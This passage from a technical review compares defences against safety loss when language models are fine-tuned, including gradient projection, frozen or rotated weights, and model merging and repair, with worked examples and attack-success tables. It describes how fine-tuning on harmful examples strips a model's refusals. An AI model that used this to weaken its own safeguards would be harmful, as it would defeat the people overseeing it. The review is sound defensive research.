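If the inner product ⟨g_s, g_u⟩ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) is negative, the task step makes the refusal less likely, and SPF treats this as a conflict. Otherwise SPF takes the task step unchanged.

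When there is a conflict, SPF reshapes the gradients into one matrix per layer, G_s and G_u. It finds the k strongest output directions of G_s, makes them the columns of U_k, and removes them from the task gradient:

G = G_u − U_k U_kᵀ G_u

SaLoRA uses the same kind of output-side projector, but it computes the directions once, from activations. SPF recomputes them at every conflicting step.

For a layer with one input and two outputs, each gradient is a single column. Let g_s = (1, 2) and g_u = (3, −4). Their inner product is 3 − 8 = −5, so they conflict. The part of g_u along g_s is (−1, −2), and removing it leaves (4, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first-order effects are:

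| Step | Change in weights | Change in safety loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | (−0.3, 0.4) | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Filtered | (−0.4, 0.2) | 0 | −2.0 |

The filtered step does no first-order harm to safety and keeps 80% of the progress on the task.

The match is looser in a real layer. With k = 10, the protected directions hold 85% of the safety gradient on Llama-3.1-8B, measured by squared singular values, so some conflict can remain. The filter also removes everything the task gradient would change along those output directions, including parts that don't conflict. SPF tests for conflict across the whole model but applies the filter in every layer, so it can discard useful changes from layers where the two gradients agreed. The loss of useful changes should still be small, since 10 directions are only 0.24% of a layer's 4,096 outputs. In tests with different values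 of k, 10 was enough to stop nearly all unsafe responses, while 100 or more noticeably reduced maths accuracy.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues say the filter can be this narrow because safety gradients have low rank. The ten strongest directions hold 85% to 90% of the safety gradient in their three models, compared with 32% to 48% for maths and code. But a layer's gradient is a sum of one rank-one matrix per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are short and similar, so they would probably give a low-rank gradient even if they had nothing to do with safety. Comparing them with short, repetitive harmless replies would have been more informative.

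The paper also proves a bound on how far safety can drift. If a step is exactly orthogonal to the safety gradient, only curvature can raise the safety loss, by at most

½ · L_s · η² · ‖G‖²

where L_s limits how quickly the safety gradient can change. This speaks to the objection in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training bends back towards sensitive directions. SPF can follow those directions as they move because it keeps recomputing them. The bound assumes plain gradient descent and a projector that removes the whole safety gradient, and neither holds in the experiments.

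### SPF's results

Zhang, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three models for five epochs on maths problems, on database queries ("code") or on 100 harmful examples. For two of the models, the table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, then the task score, which is accuracy for maths and word overlap with the correct query for code.

| Model and data | Aligned model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
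| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5% / 76.7% | 7.6% / 84.9% | 0.0% / 84.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% / 26.4% | 28.5% / 98.3% | 0.0% / 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | 1.5% / – | 95.5% / – | 1.9% / – |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6% / 28.5% | 29.4% / 51.5% | 1.8% / 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% / 12.8% | 34.5% / 85.6% | 4.2% / 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B, harmful | 23.6% / – | 98.5% / – | 24.0% / – |

SPF kept essentially the whole task gain. Models fine-tuned on harmful data with SPF stayed almost exactly as safe as they had been, as one would expect from a filter that only blocks changes. More surprisingly, Mistral became far safer after fine-tuning on clean data than it had been before, although SPF never takes a step on safety data. The paper's explanation is that SPF blocks task steps that weaken refusals and keeps those that happen to strengthen them. If so, the model might also start refusing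 harmless requests. The evaluation covers task scores and general knowledge but doesn't measure such refusals.

SPF's protection also lasted, with attack success staying near zero over 20 epochs. The best competing method reached 26.4% when Llama trained on harmful data for that long. When the training data mixed maths problems with harmful examples, SPF had an attack success rate of 0.0% and a maths accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 5.4% and 84.0% for EnchTable, the best post-hoc repair in that comparison. SPF took 28% more GPU time than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison leaves out the methods most like SPF, including SafeGrad, AsFT and GuardSpace.

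### SafeGrad removes one direction and adds a safety step

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use the same conflict test but remove less. They treat the whole safety gradient as a single vector and subtract only the part of the task gradient that lies along it, as in the two-number example above. They then add the safety gradient itself, with weight ρ:

step gradient = g_u − (⟨g_u, g_s⟩ / ‖g_s‖²) · g_s + ρ · g_s

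The middle term applies only when the inner product is negative. Both extra terms are multiples of g_s, so the projection raises the weight on the safety gradient by just enough to cancel the conflict. SafeGrad is therefore close to ordinary training on a mixture of task and safety data, except that it recomputes the safety weight at every step.

The safety loss is also different because it measures, on 100 safety examples, how far the model's probabilities for every possible next token have moved from the aligned model's (the KL divergence). This gives more information per example than training on a fixed refusal. With only ten examples, the harmful score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the ordinary loss.

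Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad with LoRA adapters, although the formula works for any set of trainable weights. The results below are for Gemma-3-4B on film reviews (SST2). The harmful score is the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
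| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 44.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

SafeInstr and Lisa, which also train on safety examples, fail as the share of harmful data rises, while SafeGrad barely changes. With 20% harmful data, SafeGrad's harmful score was 4.4% with the KL loss and 11.7% with the ordinary loss, compared with 32.7% for SafeInstr. The projection probably explains part of the gap between 32.7% and 11.7%, but it is unclear how much, because SafeGrad also uses safety examples at every step, while SafeInstr only mixes 100 of them into the data. No reported experiment uses the KL loss without the projection. The KL version used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as plain LoRA, partly because it runs the aligned model alongside the one in training.

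The two papers disagree about whether training on clean data conflicts with safety. Yi and colleagues conclude that it doesn't, because the average cosine between the task and safety gradients was 0.02 when no examples were harmful, compared with −0.16 when all were. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found mostly negative cosines even for maths and code. Both measurements could be right, since gradients can conflict at many individual steps even if the average is near zero, and the papers used different models and safety losses. But if benign gradients never conflicted with safety, a filter like SPF's would do nothing on clean data, and ordinary fine-tuning on that data shouldn't have weakened refusals.

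A customer may also train the same model on several tasks in a row, and the safety-relevant directions can change after each one. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) addresses this case. According to *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026), SafeAnchor estimates a safety subspace from Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities depend on each trainable parameter. It updates this subspace as tasks arrive and projects the task gradients away from it. It also monitors safety and trains on safety examples again when safety falls. SafeAnchor works on LoRA parameters, but updating the subspace between tasks doesn't require adapters.

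### Why Adam can leave the permitted subspace

Both gradient filters share a weakness with CWAC's algorithm: they project the gradient, but the optimiser then rescales it. Adam and its variant AdamW keep two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The step is then −η · m/√v, leaving out a small constant and a correction for the averages starting at zero. Dividing by √v rescales the entries.

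In the earlier example, the filtered gradient was (4, −2). On Adam's first step, m/√v is the sign of each entry, so the weights change by (−η, +η). The safety gradient was (1, 2), so the safety loss rises by −η + 2η = η. The unfiltered gradient (3, −4) has the same signs and would have produced the same step, so the projection had no effect.

Later steps depend on more than signs, but the rescaling still changes the direction whenever the entries of v differ. Momentum also causes a problem because the average m contains gradients from earlier steps, which SPF filtered against an older safety subspace or didn't filter because there was no conflict. The projection also doesn't affect AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

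As with CWAC, projecting the optimizer's final step would fix this. Removing the part of (−η, +η) along (1, 2) gives (−1.2η, 0.6η), which still lowers the task loss and leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. Zhang, Ma and colleagues used AdamW with β₁ = 0.5, lower than the usual 0.9, which limits the influence of old gradients but not the rescaling. Yi and colleagues also used AdamW. They plot the cosine between the two gradients after projection and find it clamped at zero, but the projection guarantees this, and the plot doesn't measure the step AdamW takes. SafeGrad's added safety gradient can correct some of the drift afterwards. SPF has no such correction, so its near-perfect results suggest either that the distortion is small in practice or that SPF works partly for a reason other than exact orthogonality.

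### Freezing neurons and rotated coefficients

Freezing a weight avoids the problem because Adam then has no gradient to rescale. The hard part is choosing which weights to freeze. SN-Tune, from a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, selects neurons, the individual units of a layer together with their weights. As Kim and colleagues describe and apply it, the method finds the neurons that matter most for safety, which make up at most 1% of the model's parameters, and freezes them while the rest of the model learns the task.

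Kim and colleagues argue that safety can't be isolated in individual weights. Suppose one output of a layer has the weights (3, 1), and harmful prompts produce the input (1, 1), so the output is 3 + 1 = 4. Freezing only the first weight doesn't protect this output, because the second can still change it. Freezing both would protect it but leave nothing to train. To preserve the output, training only has to keep the sum of the two weights at 4.

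Their method, WSR-Tune, changes coordinates so that a single number can represent such a sum. It has four steps.

1. Run harmful prompts with safe refusals through the model, and collect each layer's input activations as the columns of a matrix H.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ and make them the columns of U, starting with the direction these examples use most.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights as W̃ = WU. The entry in row i and column j is now the response of output i to input direction j.
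4. Add up the absolute gradient of the safety loss for each entry of W̃ over the safety examples, freeze the 10% with the highest totals in each layer, and train the others.

The layer computes W̃Uᵀh for an input h, so the rewriting alone does not change its output. In the example, the new directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the weights (3, 1) become 4/√2 and 2/√2. Freezing the first coefficient fixes the sum of the original weights at 4. Training can still change (3, 1) to (5, −1), which raises the output for the input (1, −1) from 2 to 6 and leaves the output for (1, 1) at 4.

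GuardSpace starts from the same matrix of activations, but its null-space projector blocks the chosen input directions for every output. WSR-Tune can protect different directions for different outputs, since it doesn't have to freeze entire columns of W̃. WSR-Tune therefore uses the 10% more selectively but lacks GuardSpace's guarantee, because many outputs can still respond differently to harmful prompts.

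The frozen coefficients don't isolate safety either. On examples not used in the construction, the protected directions carried 53% of the activation energy (the sum of squared activations) for safety examples and 36% for maths problems. Choosing 10% of the original weights in the same way gave 32% and 29%. The rotation therefore made the protection more specific to safety, but the overlap with maths was still large.

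### WSR-Tune against other methods

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned for three epochs on clean GSM8K data. The table shows attack success rate, then maths accuracy. Attack success is the average over plain AdvBench requests and three kinds of disguised prompt: AutoDAN and PAIR, which generate disguises automatically, and PAP, which uses persuasion. RESTA and Safe Delta repair the model after fine-tuning. AsFT uses a LoRA adapter here, and the other methods use full fine-tuning.

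| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 20.78 / 41.17 | 10.04 / 45.94 | 3.62 / 67.32 |
| RESTA | 10.56 / 36.92 | 10.34 / 44.20 | 1.82 / 66.87 |
| Safe Delta | 5.57 / 19.79 | 0.97 / 28.43 | 3.82 / 66.87 |
| AsFT | 5.27 / 19.71 | 0.86 / 28.43 | 3.72 / 71.57 |
| SN-Tune | 27.18 / 38.99 | 28.97 / 48.22 | 37.55 / 69.52 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.90 / 38.99 | 1.35 / 49.58 | 2.68 / 70.81 |

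On the two Llama models, WSR-Tune gives by far the best combination of safety and maths accuracy. AsFT and Safe Delta are slightly safer, but their maths accuracy is far lower. Their accuracy is also nearly the same as each other's on each model, which may mean that both methods left the model close to its starting point. The comparison doesn't give the accuracy before fine-tuning, so readers can't check this or calculate how much fine-tuning improved it. In Yang and colleagues' own GSM8K tests, however, AsFT was about as accurate as plain LoRA.

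The order changes on Qwen, where RESTA is the safest, with an attack success rate of 1.82%, but WSR-Tune is about four points more accurate than RESTA. Full training left Qwen with an attack success rate of only 3.62%, so no method had much to repair. Gemma-2-9B was also fairly safe after full training, at 5.37%, and WSR-Tune lowered this only to 4.99%.

SN-Tune left all three models less safe than full training did, by as much as 34 points on Qwen. Freezing under 1% of the weights might not help, but it is hard to see why it would do this much damage. Kim and colleagues also froze safety neurons chosen by a different procedure, which reduced attack success on Llama-2-7B to 15.77%. Something else in the SN-Tune runs was probably responsible, perhaps the safety training that came before the task, so the results are weak evidence against freezing neurons in general.

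On Llama-2-7B, plain requests never succeeded under any method in the table, so all the differences come from disguised prompts. The scoring only checks whether a response begins with a listed refusal phrase, so it can overstate harm, as Hsu and colleagues' rule can. Kim and colleagues therefore rescored the same Llama responses with WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, among other things. The rates changed little. On Llama-2-7B, they were now 17.64% for full training, 10.46% for RESTA and 7.44% for WSR-Tune. This rules out the phrase list as the source of the result, though WildGuard's check also measured refusal, not harm.

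The paper also covers adapters and retests two earlier methods, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA. On Llama-2-7B, plain LoRA had an attack success rate of 25.86% and an accuracy of 36.16%. Safe LoRA lowered the attack success rate to 8.27% but also lowered accuracy to 31.08%. WSR-Tune's LoRA version had an attack success rate of 7.42% and an accuracy of 33.45%. SaLoRA's attack success rate was 30.75%, and it was less safe than plain LoRA on four of the six chat models tested. This contradicts the large improvements reported in SaLoRA's own paper, which tested mostly with plain requests.

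Protected full training isn't always better than an unprotected adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on competition maths, WSR-Tune had an attack success rate of 5.62% and an accuracy of 13.70%, while plain LoRA had 5.82% and 25.30%. Full training without protection reached only 12.12% accuracy, so the full-training settings may have suited that model badly.

### How much the rotation adds

WSR-Tune combines a mask that marks which coefficients to freeze with a rotation that changes what each coefficient represents. Kim and colleagues tested the mask alone by freezing the highest-scoring 10% of the original weights.

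| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Mask in the original coordinates | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Mask after rotation (WSR-Tune) | 6.90% | 38.99% |

The mask alone provided 84% of the safety improvement and kept more accuracy. The remaining difference of 2.3 points is within the range that small changes to WSR-Tune produced. Freezing 20% of the coefficients gave an attack success rate of 5.59%, and freezing 30% gave 8.07%. Adding a random rotation of the layer's outputs, which carries no information about safety, gave 8.21%. Using half the safety examples to choose the mask gave 9.09%. All the runs used the same random seed, so they provide no direct estimate of the noise.

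An experiment on another version of Llama-2-7B, which Kim and colleagues safety-tuned themselves, gives stronger evidence that the rotation helps. After full training, attacks succeeded 53.84% of the time. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced this to 33.95%, and freezing 10% after the rotation reduced it to 14.67%. Without the rotation, even freezing half of the weights reduced it only to 18.43%. The rotation may therefore matter more when the model's safety is fragile to begin with.

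The rotation adds a modest amount of computation for a provider. Computing it took about ten minutes on one GPU, compared with 39 minutes for the training itself, and the provider can reuse it for every customer of the same model. Freezing as little as 1% of the rotated coefficients gave an attack success rate of 6.82% and an accuracy of 38.82%, about as good as freezing 10%. But these tests used only clean task data. With contaminated data, training could still change at least 90% of the coefficients to fit the harmful examples, and unlike SPF or SafeGrad, WSR-Tune doesn't check during training whether a step is weakening refusals.

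## Merging the fine-tuned model with the aligned model

Merging mixes the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model, or of a model trained to be especially safe. It aims to keep the fine-tuned model's task skills and the other model's refusals. Unlike gradient filters and frozen weights, it requires only the finished weights, not control over training. Merging methods differ mainly in whether they use one mixing ratio for the whole model or treat each layer or weight separately.

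### Averaging two whole models

The simplest merge is a weighted average of all the weights:

W = (1 − α)·W_aligned + α·W_fine-tuned = W_aligned + αΔW

The merged model is the fine-tuned model at α = 1 and the aligned model at α = 0. The right-hand side shows that averaging only shrinks the update evenly. Averaging is therefore close to a control that was missing from the tests of Safe LoRA and CSULoRA, in which the whole update is shrunk evenly.

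The toy update used throughout, with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), shifts the layer's output by (4, 2) on the harmful input (1, 0) and by (6, 8) on the task input (1, 2). Averaging with α = 0.5 halves these shifts to (2, 1) and (3, 4). Any other α also scales both by the same factor, so averaging can't remove the harmful shift without removing the useful one. The null-space projector removed the harmful shift entirely and left (2, 6) of the useful one.

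Averaging can still be a good bargain, because equal shrinkage of the weights needn't have equal effects on behaviour. In the two-weight model used to study timing, free training went from (0, 0) to (1, 1), lowering the task loss from 2.5 to 0 and raising harm from 0 to 1.2. At a point α of the way along that line, the values are

task loss = 2.5·(1 − α)², harm = 1.2·α²

With α = 0.8, the model keeps 96% of the improvement on the task but only 64% of the harm. The task loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so moving a short way back toward the aligned model raises it only slightly. Moving further back sacrifices more task performance for the same reduction in harm. Averaging needs α = 0.41 to match projection's harm of 0.2, and its task loss is then 0.87, compared with 0.5 for projection. Averaging can also only produce models on the straight line between the two originals, while constrained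 training can search for a better model off that line.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested averaging on three models and four tasks, using only benign data. They trained LoRA adapters with three random seeds and averaged the results, which makes the figures steadier than most in this field. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the value with the best task score on validation data, so the method needs no safety data. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, then the task score, both out of 100. The task score is accuracy for reasoning and code, and similarity to reference answers for medical advice and tool use.

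| Task | Llama-3-8B: aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Qwen-2.5-7B: aligned | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.2 / 61.3 | 12.4 / 67.8 | 6.4 / 69.2 | 9.1 / 24.2 | 17.9 / 65.9 | 12.3 / 67.0 |
| Medical advice | 1.2 / 52.4 | 38.9 / 57.1 | 4.1 / 57.4 | 9.1 / 52.7 | 12.4 / 57.5 | 11.1 / 57.2 |
| Code | 1.2 / 71.6 | 11.7 / 74.2 | 4.3 / 75.3 | 9.1 / 85.9 | 8.0 / 88.1 | 7.9 / 89.4 |
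| Tool use | 1.2 / 89.8 | 3.5 / 89.9 | 2.4 / 92.7 | 9.1 / 93.6 | 8.1 / 93.7 | 9.4 / 94.9 |

These are impressive results for such a crude method. On Llama, averaging removed most or close to most of the added risk in three of the four tasks and raised the task score in all four. The third model, Gemma-2-2B, stayed fairly safe throughout, answering at most 5.8% of harmful requests after fine-tuning and 3.0% after averaging. Across all twelve combinations of model and task, averaging improved the task score in nine and lowered it very slightly in the other three. Fine-tuning had probably moved the weights slightly too far, and averaging corrected that. Averaging also restored most of Llama's lost ability to follow detailed instructions. But the averaged Llama models still answered two to five times as many harmful requests as the aligned model.

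The choice of α matters a great deal, and the task score is a poor guide to it. Farn and colleagues also tried two variants of averaging. DARE randomly drops part of the update and enlarges the rest, and SLERP follows an arc between the models instead of a straight line. On Llama's medical task, both scored slightly higher than plain averaging (57.6 and 57.9 against 57.4) but left attack success at 23.4% and 24.3% instead of 4.1%. A likely reason is that the values of α chosen in validation were closer to 1 for these variants. If so, a customer who tunes α for an extra half-point of task score can lose most of the safety that merging restored.

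Farn and colleagues' other baselines included weight decay, which looks like the same shrinkage applied during training. With weight decay, attack success on Llama's reasoning task was 30.7%, higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. But this is weak evidence about shrinkage, because at their learning rate of 0.0001, the strongest decay they tried would shrink the adapter's matrices by at most 2.5% over 500 steps.

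### RESTA adds a safety vector

Averaging moves the weights back along whatever path fine-tuning took. RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) moves them in a separate direction chosen for safety. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, assume that the customer's update is the sum of a wanted task change T and an unwanted step away from safety:

ΔW = T − λS

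Here S is a safety vector and λ measures the damage. (The "vector" is a full set of weight changes, with one matrix per layer.) RESTA adds γS to the fine-tuned weights, which leaves

W_aligned + T − (λ − γ)S

If γ equals λ, the damage cancels exactly and the whole task change survives.

The alignment matrix would be one candidate for S, but Bhardwaj and colleagues reject it because it also contains what the model learned about being helpful. They instead make a harmful twin of the aligned model and subtract it:

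S = W_aligned − W_harmful

To train the twin, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on an ordinary instruction dataset and asked it 550 harmful questions. They sampled 100 questions that it had answered unsafely, according to GPT-4, and fine-tuned the aligned model on those questions and answers to produce W_harmful. The twin should be as helpful as the aligned model and differ mainly in how readily it produces harmful answers. A provider can compute S once and add it to every customer's model.

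If harmful training changed the toy layer by a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0), S is the negative of that matrix. Adding S to ΔW with γ = 1 gives rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), so the shift on the harmful input falls from (4, 2) to (1, 1), while the task shift falls only from (6, 8) to (3, 7). Averaging would need α = 0.76 to keep a task shift of the same length, and the harmful input would still shift by about (3.0, 1.5), so adding a well-chosen direction appears to work better than scaling all of ΔW by a single number.

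The method's weakness is that λ differs between customers and nobody observes it. If γ is too small, some damage remains. If it is too large, the repair moves the model past its aligned state. Even a model that fine-tuning did not damage receives the full correction. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, on code and on maths. RESTA lowered the average harmful score (the percentage of answers GPT-4 judged unsafe) across these tasks and three sets of harmful questions from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. On their own set of 550 questions, the score fell from 33.6% to 12.2% with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.3% with full fine-tuning, but they had used 100 of those questions to derive the safety vector, so the other three sets are a fairer test.

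Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the models kept most of their task performance, and RESTA kept most of the maths accuracy in Kim and colleagues' retest. *SafeMERGE* found much larger losses. Fine-tuning had raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 54.6% to 77.0%, and RESTA lowered it to 56.3%. The two groups built their vectors differently, and *SafeMERGE* used other harmful data because the original set was unavailable. The recipe for the harmful twin clearly matters. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) found the default recipe too weak to repair models fine-tuned on harmful data, and strengthened it with more epochs and trainable layers.

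### SafeMERGE repairs only some layers

SafeMERGE combines Safe LoRA's way of finding suspect layers with merging as the cure. It applies the same cosine test, with the same substitute matrix C, and merges each layer that falls below the threshold τ with the corresponding layer of a safety-tuned model:

ΔW_merged = α·ΔW_task + (1 − α)·ΔW_safe

The other layers keep their updates. ΔW_safe comes from a second LoRA adapter, which the provider trains on harmful requests paired with safe answers. This adapter doesn't depend on the customer's task, so one is enough for each aligned model. Training it takes little data, and more data doesn't always make the model safer. On Qwen-2, the safety-tuned model's harmful score was 15.5% with 100 examples, 6.8% with 500 and 9.2% with 2,500, so the provider has to train several adapters and pick the safest.

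The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. With these, SafeMERGE changed 28 of 64 layers on Llama-2, 29 of 64 on Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 on the two Qwen models. The best α was 0.8 on the Llama models and 0.7 on Qwen-2, so the changed layers kept most of their task update.

The comparison covers four models, each fine-tuned on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The table shows averages over the two tasks. Each cell gives the harmful score, then task accuracy. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe. "Whole-model merge" is *SafeMERGE*'s version of Farn and colleagues' method, with a fixed merging weight of 0.5.

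| Model | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Whole-model merge | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 / 38.9 | 20.2 / 50.0 | 8.8 / 45.2 | 6.7 / 41.0 | 10.5 / 48.8 | 7.8 / 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 / 74.1 | 25.9 / 78.5 | 13.9 / 77.3 | 11.1 / 75.0 | 15.9 / 78.1 | 9.0 / 78.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 / 66.0 | 25.7 / 74.9 | 17.5 / 73.9 | 18.7 / 68.3 | 20.9 / 78.6 | 8.4 / 76.6 |
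| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 / 63.9 | 21.2 / 77.9 | 16.3 / 71.7 | 17.0 / 65.3 | 18.3 / 78.6 | 10.6 / 79.0 |

SafeMERGE kept all or nearly all of the task gain on every model and was the safest method on three of the four. RESTA was slightly safer on Llama-2, but averaged over the four models it kept only about a sixth of the task gain, while the whole-model merge kept about two thirds. The whole-model merge was safer but less accurate than Safe LoRA on every model, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Safe LoRA's choice of layers works better than shrinking the fine-tuning changes evenly across all layers. That would require comparing the two methods' accuracy at equal safety.

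SafeMERGE made three of the models safer than their original aligned versions. Shrinking the fine-tuning update can't easily explain this, because shrinking it to zero only restores the aligned model. The safety-tuned adapter must be adding safety of its own, so SafeMERGE is partly extra safety training. Merging the same layers with the aligned model instead (setting ΔW_safe to zero) would show how much the adapter contributes. The added safety might also make the model refuse harmless requests. Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following held steady, but those tests aren't designed to detect such refusals.

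*SafeMERGE* also comes close to testing whether it is better to add safety during fine-tuning or afterwards. It compares its method with SafeInstr, which adds safety examples during fine-tuning, here drawn from the same collection used to train SafeMERGE's safety-tuned adapter. With 2,500 of these examples, SafeInstr averaged a harmful score of 12.0% and an accuracy of 70.3% over the eight runs, against 8.9% and 71.0% for SafeMERGE. Learning safety separately and adding it afterwards worked at least as well as learning it alongside the task. The comparison slightly favours SafeMERGE because its threshold and merging weight were tuned on plots of GSM8K accuracy against DirectHarm scores, the same measures used to report the results.

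The evidence for the layer rule itself is less convincing. *SafeMERGE* also tried choosing layers by the distance between an update and its projection instead of the angle. On Llama-3.1, this gave a GSM8K accuracy of 42.1% and a harmful score of 17.4%, compared with 78.5% and 8.8% for the cosine. But the aligned model scored 73.8% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, so a merged model that scores more than 30 points lower probably failed for some reason other than the choice of layers. All of these tests used clean data and plain requests, so they don't show how SafeMERGE performs with contaminated data or disguised prompts.

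Merging by layers also leaves a mismatch between layers that only further training could remove. The untouched layers were trained on the task while the suspect layers had their full updates, and the safety-tuned layers come from a different training run. With α at 0.7 or 0.8, the mismatch seems small, since accuracy barely drops.

Some repairs work at a scale between whole layers and single weights. *SLDR* (2026) describes two such methods. NLSR finds the neurons that matter most for safety and transplants the corresponding changes from a safer reference model. Antidote deletes parameters associated with harmful behaviour.

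### Safe Delta decides weight by weight

*Safe Delta* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each entry of ΔW as a separate change that the repair can keep or discard. The method first estimates how much the fine-tuning reduced safety. It then selects the changes that preserve the most task performance within a limit on total safety loss, and adds a compensating vector to offset the loss that remains. The derivation below is simplified, and the paper's own estimates may differ from it.

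Let u_i be the value of change i for the task and c_i its cost in safety. Let z_i be 1 if the repair keeps the change and 0 if it restores the aligned weight. With ε for the total cost allowed, the problem is

maximise Σ u_i z_i subject to Σ c_i z_i ≤ ε

Now put a price μ on each unit of safety cost. Keeping change i is worth u_i − μc_i, which is positive when

u_i / c_i > μ

The repair should therefore rank all the changes by task value per unit of safety lost and keep them from the top until the total safety loss reaches the limit ε. The threshold μ is the ratio at that cutoff. This method falls short of the optimum by at most the value of one change, which is negligible among billions.

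Consider one output with two input weights, and suppose a harmful prompt produces the input (2, 1). Fine-tuning changed the weights by (1, 3). Measure each cost as the squared shift in output that the change would cause by itself, and each value as the squared size of the change:

| Change | Value | Safety cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight, +1 | 1 | (2 · 1)² = 4 | 0.25 |
| Second weight, +3 | 9 | (1 · 3)² = 9 | 1 |

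With a budget of 9, the rule keeps the second change and discards the first. The output on the harmful prompt still shifts by 3. The compensating step can cancel this shift by setting the change in the first weight to −1.5, since 2 · (−1.5) + 3 = 0. A task input of (0, 1) still gets its full shift of 3, but a task input of (1, 1) now gets only 1.5, down from 4 under the original update. The compensating step thus protects safety by adjusting the weights whose changes were discarded, and this can reduce the task's shift more than the selection did. If the customer's task needed the first weight to rise, no later step restores that increase.

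Lu and colleagues tested Safe Delta on four datasets of different kinds and sizes, and report that it consistently preserved safety without reducing the gain from fine-tuning on benign data. Kim and colleagues retested it on Llama-2-7B and also found that it preserved safety, but that it halved maths accuracy.

*TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency across datasets more severely. Li and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B for five epochs, either on purely harmful examples or on a task dataset mixed with harmful examples. They then applied each repair, including their own method, TRACE. The table shows harmful scores for Llama (100% minus the share of responses judged safe).

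| Training data | No repair | RESTA | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 82% | 1% | 82% | 82% | 0% |
| 500 harmful examples | 90% | 85% | 92% | 88% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 89% | 92% | 77% | 85% | 0% |
| Summaries + harmful | 89% | 87% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| Database queries + harmful | 80% | 79% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Maths + harmful | 88% | 79% | 8% | 2% | 0% |

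Safe Delta repaired the mixed cases almost completely and the purely harmful ones hardly at all. The results on Qwen were similar, with harmful scores of 0% on all three mixed sets and 56% to 85% on the harmful ones. This is surprising because purely harmful data leave no task gain to protect, so the repair could discard the whole update. A possible explanation is that Safe Delta's estimate of safety loss depends more on how far the weights moved than on how much safety the model lost. If the estimate grows with the square of each change, as in the example above, a short run on 100 examples may produce an update so small that nearly all of it fits within the budget ε. Safe Delta would then keep nearly everything, which would explain why its score equals that of the unrepaired model. A long run on mixed data produces a larger update, which exceeds the budget and triggers a real repair.

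RESTA failed in almost the opposite way. Its safety vector fully repaired Llama after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples but did almost nothing after 500 or 1,000. One would expect this from a fixed γ when λ varies. But the datasets also differ in content, and RESTA failed on Qwen even with 100 examples.

Like RESTA, TRACE uses one reusable addition to the weights, but it trains that addition directly. The provider simulates a damaging fine-tuning run on its own mixture of harmful and benign data. After each step, it updates a LoRA adapter so that the damaged model with the adapter attached refuses harmful requests and still performs benign tasks. This trains the adapter to work at many levels of damage, and the provider adds it unchanged to every customer's model. In all tests on both models, harmful scores were at most 6%, and task performance stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired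 model's.

These figures come from the developers of the winning method, and they are hard to reconcile with some earlier ones. In its own paper, the gradient filter SPF held attack success at 1.9% after training on 100 harmful examples, but here it left Llama with a harmful score of 89%. That gap is too large to be noise, so either SPF is much more fragile than its paper suggests or Li and colleagues' version didn't work as intended. If TRACE's results hold up, however, they weaken the case that safety must be protected during training, because TRACE restored refusals after heavy contamination with almost no loss in task performance.

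### IRR compensates for what it removes

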